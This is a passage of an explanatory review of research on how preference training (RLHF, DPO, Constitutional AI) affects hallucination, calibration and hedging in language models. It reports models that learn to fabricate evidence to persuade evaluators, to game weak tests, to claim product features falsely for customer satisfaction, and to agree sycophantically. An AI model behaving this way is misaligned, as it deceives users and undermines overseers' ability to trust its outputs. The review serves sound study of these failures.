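Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. But they call the improvement in human ratings "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic grader exaggerated the gains from reinforcement learning. Some of the questions had been chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. On the remaining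 questions, the gain was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

The automatic scores are still useful for comparing truthfulness with informativeness. The scores here are for the 175-billion-parameter models. The "cautious" prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

| Model | True, normal prompt | True and informative, normal prompt | True, cautious prompt | True and informative, cautious prompt |
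|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised model | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO without pretraining text | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the normal prompt, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true answers by 23 points but the share of true and informative answers by only 2, so nearly all the additional true answers told the user little. After reinforcement learning, almost every true answer was also informative. The grader's bias makes the size of that gain doubtful. Oddly, InstructGPT gave fewer true answers with the cautious prompt than without it.

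Instructions to labellers can change how a model words an answer without making it more factual. Ouyang and colleagues picked out an example in which they asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. It replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. They suspect that the model learned to hedge because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty.

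Ouyang and colleagues also asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model attributed several theories to unnamed experts, then added that no hard evidence supported any of them. The answer was hedged but still fabricated. The researchers blame a shortage of false-premise questions in the training data.

### A 25% fall on a multiple-choice test

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that ordinary preference training made models less truthful than their pretrained starting points. They used open models, three from Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and one Llama with 7 billion. The training data came from an Anthropic dataset in which each example has a conversation, a chosen reply and a rejected one. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen replies in about 100,000 examples, then trained one copy of the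 fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO.

They then gave the models TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, with one correct answer among four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both algorithms, and the supervised stage caused most of the fall.

The 25% is almost certainly a relative figure. On a test of moral judgement, Li and colleagues describe a fall in the error rate from 57% to an average of 39% as a 31% improvement, which is true only in relative terms. A 25% fall in accuracy could therefore mean a drop from 32% to 24%, for example. Random guessing would score between 20% and 25%, so small models may have started only slightly above chance.

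In this experiment the supervised stage caused the decline, whereas in InstructGPT it produced the lowest hallucination rate. The training examples may explain part of the difference. People wrote InstructGPT's examples, while the replies that Li and colleagues used came from another language model. Goldberg expected that a model trained to imitate another model with different knowledge would learn to guess.

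Li and colleagues also updated all the parameters of each model. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) links this kind of fine-tuning to a loss of knowledge, and traces many of the resulting wrong words to the fine-tuning data. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, models mostly learned the style of the examples.

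The results also depend on the type of test. A multiple-choice question shows whether a model picks a true statement over specific false ones, and a program can grade it without error. This makes it a good test of whether training has made the model more likely to choose common misconceptions, but it doesn't measure what the model would write in its own words. A model might choose the right option about coughing and heart attacks, then answer the same question in free text with a correct "no" and an invented clinical trial to support it. Another might choose the wrong option but never bring up that misconception unprompted. A small model trained on conversations could also get worse at choosing from a list without forgetting any facts.

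So the result is fair evidence that this kind of training doesn't reliably make small models more truthful. But a developer can't use it to estimate how often a chatbot will fabricate something in a paragraph the chatbot writes itself.

### Seven newer models before and after DPO

A more recent comparison does use free text. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models with standard DPO as a baseline for their own method. The preference pairs came from Skywork, a dataset with labels from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinations.

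| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | −12.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | +5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | −3.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | +2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | +4.4 |

After standard DPO, the hallucination rate rose in five of the seven models and fell in the two that had the highest rates before training. The average rate barely changed, from 22.0% to 22.1%. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that standard DPO frequently makes factuality worse, because it rewards fluent and confident answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports a weaker conclusion than that.

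Some of the changes are also small enough to be noise. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which would fit a test set of 500 prompts. If so, the rise for Qwen2.5-14B amounts to four answers. A rough calculation on that assumption, treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, puts only the rises for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B and the fall for Qwen3-8B more than two standard errors from zero. The average factuality score is also inconsistent with the hallucination rate for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, where both rose slightly.

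Another weakness is the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which can miss errors about facts it hasn't learned. The training data may also have been unusual. Chaduvula and colleagues added synthetic false answers to the Skywork pairs and rebalanced the mixture. If the standard DPO runs used that mixture, they may have included more pairs whose preferred answer was false than ordinary preference data does.

All seven models had already been instruction-tuned before this experiment, so the comparison measures the effect of *more* preference training on a working chatbot. The 41% and 21% figures for GPT-3 and InstructGPT instead show the effect of training that started from a pretrained model, which has a lot to gain from learning to answer a question properly. A chatbot has already made that gain, so any harm from the preference data is easier to see.

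Tests of finished commercial models can't isolate the effect of preference training, because developers combine it with many other methods. Hu and colleagues gave models from four families 500 everyday questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The error rate ranged from 3.6% for the Gemini model to 36.4% for the DeepSeek model. Models in 2026 clearly still make such mistakes after training, but without scores from an earlier stage, nobody can tell whether preference training made the mistakes rarer or more common.

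### What raters could check

InstructGPT's closed-domain hallucination got worse during reinforcement learning, even though labellers had the source text to check answers against. Being able to check an answer doesn't help much if labellers are instructed to put helpfulness first. The reward model also has to detect unsupported details without a labeller's help during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every model they trained, including the much larger one with 175 billion parameters. Reward models of this size predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time on comparisons made by held-out labellers.

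Labellers judging answers to open-domain questions may have nothing to check them against. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip a comparison if they lacked the expertise and, to save money, had only one person judge most comparisons. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are probably easier to judge than obscure facts, since an educated labeller may know that coughing won't stop a heart attack, but few will know where a minor botanist was born. This could be why reinforcement learning helped on TruthfulQA, but nobody has tested the explanation directly on InstructGPT.

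RLHF can turn labellers' slight preference for false answers into a strong one in the model. Suppose that labellers who can't check the facts choose a detailed false answer over a plain true one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the false answer's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their scores. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so if we ignore the pretraining term, the odds shift towards the false answer by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

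Real training stops well short of that optimum, and a reward model won't reproduce a 55% preference exactly. But the calculation shows why a small bias among labellers can become a strong bias in the model. If the labellers could check a reliable source and chose the true answer 55% of the time instead, the optimum would favour the true answer by the same factor.

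## Does RLHF teach models to sound confident?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF routinely produces confident fabrication because raters mark down answers that admit doubt. In its example, a customer asks a chatbot when a parcel will arrive, and the chatbot replies that it should come within three to five business days, even though it has no access to the courier's records. The paper is philosophical and has no measurements of its own. Its argument combines three claims that could each be true without the others: that raters prefer confident wording, that reward models pick up this preference, and that the models trained on those rewards become less calibrated or more convincing when they're wrong.

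An example with invented numbers shows how these claims could combine. A rater compares a confident wrong answer with a hedged correct one. The rater catches the error 30% of the time and picks the correct answer. In the other 70% of comparisons, the rater goes by tone and picks the confident answer 80% of the time. The confident wrong answer wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives it a reward lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Reinforcement learning can turn even a lead this small into a strong bias toward the confident answer.

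The outcome depends heavily on how often the rater catches the error. If the rater catches it 37.5% of the time, the two answers tie, and at 50% the wrong answer wins only 40% of the time. But better checking doesn't remove the incentive to drop a hedge, because when both answers are correct, this rater still picks the confident one 80% of the time, a reward difference of 1.39. That preference is reasonable, since a plain correct answer is more useful than a hedged one, but it becomes a problem if the model also learns to drop the hedge from its wrong answers.

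### Raters dislike hedges more than they like emphasis

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the first preference in real training data. They took four datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and searched the answers for hedges and emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain".

| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
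|---|---|---|
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Emphatic and hedged phrases were both slightly more common in the answers that raters rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. A model trained on these choices should therefore learn to write plainly, without emphasis or hedging.

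The bias is small. If "9% less often" means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18. Raters may also be responding to correctness rather than wording. Hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, so a rater who cared only about correctness would reject more of them too. When Zhou and colleagues told nine chat models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

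Plain statements still affect users, because people hear them as confident. Zhou and colleagues ran a game in which 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and just as often when it was plain. When the AI hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Removing a hedge therefore misleads the user about as much as adding "I'm certain" would.

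In a second version, new participants saw whole answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had made the right decision. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, they decided correctly 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They decided correctly in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was by then reliable. A third group saw five hedged *correct* answers instead, scored 66% in the early rounds and recovered to 98%. The experiment was small, with 25 people in each group, but it suggests that users take longer to recover from overconfident answers than from needlessly hedged ones.

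### The reward model's version of the preference

The second claim has much better support. Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAssistant's reward model 183 questions about capitals, with replies phrased in 30 common ways. The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The order matches the raters' choices, but the gaps are far larger. For the plain and hedged averages, the Bradley-Terry formula gives σ(5.89), so the reward model predicts that a rater would pick the plain reply more than 99% of the time.

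The comparison isn't quite fair, because the replies about capitals differed in little except wording, whereas real pairs of answers also differ in length, content and correctness. But during reinforcement learning the policy can produce the same content with different wording, and leaving out the hedge then raises its reward by nearly 6 points.

The OpenAssistant model is now old. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it again beside four newer reward models, one of which was at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They kept each answer the same and changed only the opening, so "The answer is X" became "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A reward model that can do the task should rank the four possibilities like this:

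$$r(\text{correct, plain})\ \ge\ r(\text{correct, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

All five reward models usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, when the hedged one should have scored higher. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%. Because the content was fixed, the hedge must have caused the drop. The search through the preference data couldn't establish a cause.

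Old and new models share this bias on hedging, while some other biases have not lasted. The old OpenAssistant model also favoured long-winded answers to maths problems, but developers have since filtered their data to prevent that, and several newer models penalise length instead.

Fein and colleagues could reduce the hedging penalty without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers and scaled the difference to a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the representation h of each new answer before the final layer computed the score:

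$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the corrected models still scored plain answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before and after the correction. Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the corrected scores, so we don't yet know whether one would learn to hedge in the right places.

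Reward models also favor answers that state high numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from the original RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2", with the number picked at random from a high or a low range. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the dataset marked the answer as rejected.

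*Sycophancy*, agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, is a related bias. A labeller who believes a common myth may mark a correction as a mistake, and agreement is also pleasant to read. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The old OpenAssistant model had the highest rate, 63%, but a newer one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%.

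Removing a single direction didn't fix this, and it made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. Because users are often right, agreement with them is a useful clue to correctness that a reward model can't simply ignore.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The third claim is about the trained model, and it matters which kind of confidence a study measures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 found that the model's token probabilities were well calibrated on exam questions before fine-tuning and less so afterward. A reward that measured only the truth could also make calibration worse, although people often cite this result as evidence that human feedback makes models overconfident.

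Suppose that on questions of a certain type a pretrained model gives its best guess a probability of 70% and its second guess 30%. It is well calibrated, so the best guess is right 70% of the time and the second guess the other 30%. The model is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a drift penalty β of 0.1. The best guess gets 0.4 more reward on average, so the optimal policy multiplies its odds by e⁴, about 55, and its probability rises to 99%. That guess is still right only 70% of the time, so the token probabilities are now badly calibrated. But when answers are sampled from the model's probabilities, training raises the share that are right from 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) to almost 70%.

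Training with a reward adjusts a model's probabilities to favor responses that score well, rather than to predict the answer. The probabilities will therefore tend to become less well calibrated, whatever wording the raters prefer.

Users mostly don't see token probabilities, so, as DeVilling points out, even perfect calibration doesn't help them if every answer reads "The answer is X".

Models' wording seems to change during RLHF. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, one pretrained, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. The first two hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the RLHF model used emphatic phrases more often than it hedged. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and chat versions, although the chat versions had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

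Leng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The models used a fairly wide range of scores after supervised fine-tuning alone, but mostly gave scores near the top after PPO or DPO.

Higher stated confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues measured *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. This gap was 12.5 points for the invented model with 80 answers. In their results for Llama 3 8B, ordinary PPO lowered the error in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning), although they describe it as making calibration worse. For Mistral 7B answering directly, the error rose on five of six datasets, by less than 2 points each time.

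The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means stated confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Right ranked above wrong |
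|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 20.8 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 22.2 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 0.584 |

If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 92.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 93.7% after PPO. By this estimate, confidence rose by about 1 point and accuracy by almost 5, so the model became less overconfident.

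Ordinary PPO was also a weak test of the reward model's bias, because the training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores. In the third row, Leng and colleagues asked for scores in a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the original reward model, so the policy could get a higher reward by stating a higher number. When this model answered directly, it had a higher calibration error than the supervised model on five of the six datasets. On CommonsenseQA, its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These results are the clearest evidence here that a biased reward model makes the policy overconfident.

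### Two ways to correct the reward

The last two rows of the table are remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that the chosen and rejected answers each appear with a high and a low confidence score. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{chosen, high})-R(\text{chosen, low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{rejected, low})-R(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence in answers that raters liked, and the second trains it to favour low confidence in answers they didn't like.

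PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0.5. An answer that scores 1.5 with a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8 and ends at 2.3. An answer that scores −0.5 with the same confidence loses 0.8 and ends at −1.3. With a stated confidence of 0.2, the second answer would have ended at 0.1.

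Both methods cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA without reducing accuracy compared with ordinary PPO. They also preserved most of PPO's improvement in general conversation. But neither method uses the correct answers. The model learns to state high confidence when the *reward model* gives its answer a high score, and a fluent falsehood can get one. That may be why the last column barely changed. On this test, PPO-C lowered the model's stated confidence overall but made it no better at telling which of its answers were wrong. Other developers reward stated confidence according to whether the answer is correct.

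Even ordinary RLHF models can state confidence that is somewhat useful. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the PPO version of Llama 3 8B had an ECE of about 7 points, and its stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 65% of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' data, emphatic answers were also right much more often than hedged ones. Leng and colleagues cite *Just Ask for Calibration*, a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues, as an example of improving stated confidence through prompting alone. So RLHF doesn't seem to erase whatever signal the model has about its own reliability, though it can stop the model from expressing it unprompted.

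### Better arguments for wrong answers

A model can also become more convincing by improving its arguments rather than its tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used PPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark.

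For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One was fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They had noticed that people checking code usually write a couple of simple tests.

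Evaluators then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after training. They had three minutes for a passage or ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know which model had produced the output.

| Setting | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
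| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators approved more answers because they caught fewer errors. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations and statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The original model also made up evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its answer. In programming, the trained model's code was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote but failed the benchmark's tests.

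These figures suggest that raters are less likely to catch errors after training, whereas the invented example assumed a fixed chance. Evaluators withheld approval from more than half of the wrong answers about passages before training, but from only 30% to 35% afterwards. A rater's preference for confident answers that did little harm before training could do much more once errors are harder to see.

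As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the passages, these models' arguments were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. The training algorithm was the same, which suggests that the reward caused the difference. In the programming experiment, a simple rule with too few tests had a similar effect to the other imperfect rewards, so the reward needn't come from a model of human preferences.

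### The shortened stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that around 87% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, without the passage.

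Under those conditions, the policy usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, so training can improve little except how plausible the argument sounds. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the version with the general reward model, this time using the whole passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. The reward rose too, so the sign of reward hacking was gone. When they put the shortened passages back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to learn the right answers, but it can't be the only reason the original model got worse while its reward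 improved.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't mention this and that those judges had other help. In the control run, a reward for correctness did raise accuracy on the passages, which slightly complicates the criticism. If that run also used the shortened text, the model could still learn something, perhaps from the answer options alone.

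Nobody has repeated the human study with the corrected setup, so we don't know how persuasive the better-trained model's remaining mistakes would be. The rise from 46.7% to 70.2% isn't good evidence of what RLHF typically does. It more plausibly shows what RLHF does when the scorer can't check the answer, which is common when a labeller judges an obscure fact. The programming experiment had milder flaws. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

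### A shopping assistant

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the model had the relevant facts. The assistant in their simulated shop could see a table of product features, while the customer saw only the prices and asked about a feature such as 5G support. Depending on the condition, the table listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or omitted it. They tested Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and used another model to classify its claims.

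| What the table shows | Claims the feature, before | Claims the feature, after | Says it's unknown, before | Says it's unknown, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

In the last two rows, claiming that the product has the feature is a closed-domain hallucination. After training, the model made that claim most of the time and had nearly stopped admitting that it lacked information.

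Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the same feature. After RLHF, it claimed features much more often even when it gave them a low probability. They conclude that training weakened the link between the facts and the model's claims more than it confused the model about the facts. That's closer to lying, as Ren and colleagues define it, than to an honest mistake, although it doesn't establish intent.

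The reward explains a lot of this. A customer who is wrongly told that the cheapest phone supports 5G is happy until the phone arrives, and the model receives its reward before then. Chandna and colleagues separate training on users' reactions from training on paid annotators' judgements, and say that the first has already led production systems to mislead people. Annotators at least have instructions and sometimes a source to check.

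*Machine Bullshit* appeared in 2025, but its before-and-after comparisons use two small, older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Zhou and colleagues tested chatbots from 2023. The evidence on reward models applies best to 2026, because Fein and colleagues found the same penalty for hedging in recent reward models. It is harder to say how much this penalty affects today's commercial chatbots, because tests of finished models can't isolate the effect of preference training.

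## What do written principles and rules add?

Human raters tend to mark down hedged answers, and they often can't check whether an answer is true. A developer can instead write down what a good answer should do and have a language model judge answers against that description. This lets the developer ask for honesty explicitly. But the model may also favor confident wording, and a written principle doesn't contain the facts needed to apply it.

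In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without human labels for harm. They used a list of principles, which they called a constitution.

### From draft to reward model

The process starts with an assistant that has been through RLHF for helpfulness only. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, some written by people and the rest by a model. Each prompt went through the same steps:

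1. The assistant writes a draft.
2. The researchers pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the assistant to criticise its draft by that principle.
3. They ask the assistant to rewrite the draft in light of the critique.
4. They repeat the critique and the rewrite, with a new random principle each time, until they have four revisions.

They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the model stayed useful.

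In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft answer recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The critique is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. The app is made up, but the revision removes it only because it removes the whole suggestion. The critique does not address whether the app exists.

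In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate *feedback model* receives the conversation, one of 16 comparison principles and the two answers, labelled A and B, and has to complete the phrase "The answer is". The researchers take the probabilities it gives to A and B and rescale them to add up to 1. If A gets p = 0.7, the label for this pair is 0.7, whereas a human rater would simply have picked A. The natural loss for such a label is

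$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

which is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(p/(1−p)). A label of 0.7 asks for a gap of 0.85, and a label of 0.99 asks for 4.6. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

The researchers also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This improved its judgments, but it usually settled on one option while reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Without a correction, the assistant trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, which means that no label corresponded to a gap of more than about 0.41 between the reward scores of the two responses.

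Finally, Bai and colleagues combined the AI's comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons, fitted one reward model to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. The AI's comparisons were all about harm. People supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness, which would cover most ordinary factual questions, so the constitution did nothing to correct any preference those people had for confident answers.

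### An invented citation

A developer can add a principle about honesty, for example that the assistant should find and remove any claim that is false or that it can't support. Suppose a user asks whether learning the piano as an adult improves memory and wants a source. In its draft, the assistant says that it does and cites "Marlowe and Finch (2016)", an article that doesn't exist.

A critic that could search a library catalogue would find no such article, and the revision could then admit that the assistant has no specific source to offer. But in Constitutional AI, the assistant critiques its own draft from memory. It may well approve the citation, since an answer with a named source looks better supported than one without. The principle defines the fault correctly, but no rewording of it will establish whether Marlowe and Finch published anything in 2016.

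The developer could make the principle stricter and have the critic delete any citation it can't confirm. If 100 drafts each contain one citation, 60 real and 40 invented, a critic that can't tell them apart might delete half of each, leaving 30 real and 20 invented. That halves the number of invented citations, but they still make up 40% of those left, so a reader has no more reason to trust any one citation. A critic with some knowledge of the literature might instead delete 32 of the invented citations and six of the real ones. Eight of the remaining 62 would then be invented, or 13%.

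The comparison stage has the same weakness. If the feedback model assigns a probability of 0.6 that the answer with the false citation is the more honest one, the reward model learns to score that answer 0.41 higher than the other.

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, models often knew the separate facts behind a question they had got wrong. A model that critiques its own draft one claim at a time could therefore catch some of its errors, but not those that come from a gap in what it has learned.

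Harm is easier to put into a principle than truth is. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' preferences to new cases from annotators who provide evidence about a fact. The second group usually needs some credentials, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge. Coyne is writing about people, but the distinction applies equally well to a model acting as judge. Anthropic can largely settle what it counts as a harmful answer by writing it down, but it can't settle whether an article exists that way.

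### What Bai and colleagues measured

Crowdworkers evaluated the assistant in conversations where two models each offered a reply, choosing the more helpful or the less harmful one. They found the models trained with AI feedback significantly less harmful than those trained with human feedback. The new models also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which were common in the earlier ones.

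None of this measures hallucination, and the constitution hardly addresses it. None of its 16 critique principles is about truth. Two of the comparison principles mention honesty, but only in passing, as in "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless." The researchers drew principles at random, so roughly one comparison in eight, or about 23,000, would have used one of these two, and all of those comparisons were about prompts written to provoke harm.

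The paper includes 438 comparisons, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, that test whether a model can recognise the better of two answers. They don't measure whether the trained assistant makes things up less often.

Bai and colleagues also report that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even from their 52-billion-parameter model. The revisions were generally less harmful anyway, and for large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well. Inaccurate critiques would probably matter more for factual accuracy, because an assistant that acts on a mistaken critique may replace a true date with a false one.

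*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) came closer to testing honesty separately. Williams had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers on a dozen principles, including factuality and sycophancy, and trained a reward model for each. He then used their combined score as the reward for training Llama 2 7B. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to a version trained with a single reward model. But Williams reports only these preferences and the accuracy of the reward models, so we can't tell whether the factuality score made the model more factual.

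One of his results does bear on honesty. When he fitted the weights of the principles to human preference data, only the sycophancy model received a negative weight. He takes this to mean that people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. With separate scores, a developer can see such a bias and reset the weight without collecting new feedback. Resetting it slightly worsened the match with the human data, as one would expect.

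Neither paper isolates the effect of an honesty principle, and no well-known published study does. Isolating it would require training two models that differ only in whether the constitution contains the principle, then counting the false statements each one makes.

### Judging one claim at a time

The strongest evidence that AI feedback reduces hallucination comes from models that describe images. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained such models with a judge that was given the image. The image plays the same role as a supplied text, so mentioning an object that isn't in it is a closed-domain hallucination.

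Their method starts by sampling several descriptions of the same image from the same model. A language model splits each description into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question: "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The judge looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no". A description's score is

$$S=-\,n_{\text{rej}}$$

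where n_rej is the number of claims for which "no" was more probable. If the judge rejects one claim in the first description and three in the second, their scores are −1 and −3, and the first becomes the preferred answer in a pair for DPO. After training on such pairs, the model writes new descriptions and the cycle starts again.

The score doesn't count the claims that the judge accepts, so a short, safe description would beat a detailed one with a single error. To limit this, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, which kept the average difference in length below one word.

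| Model | Judge | Descriptions with an invented object | Answers with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 67.1% → 44.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | The same model | 19.4% → 4.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% |

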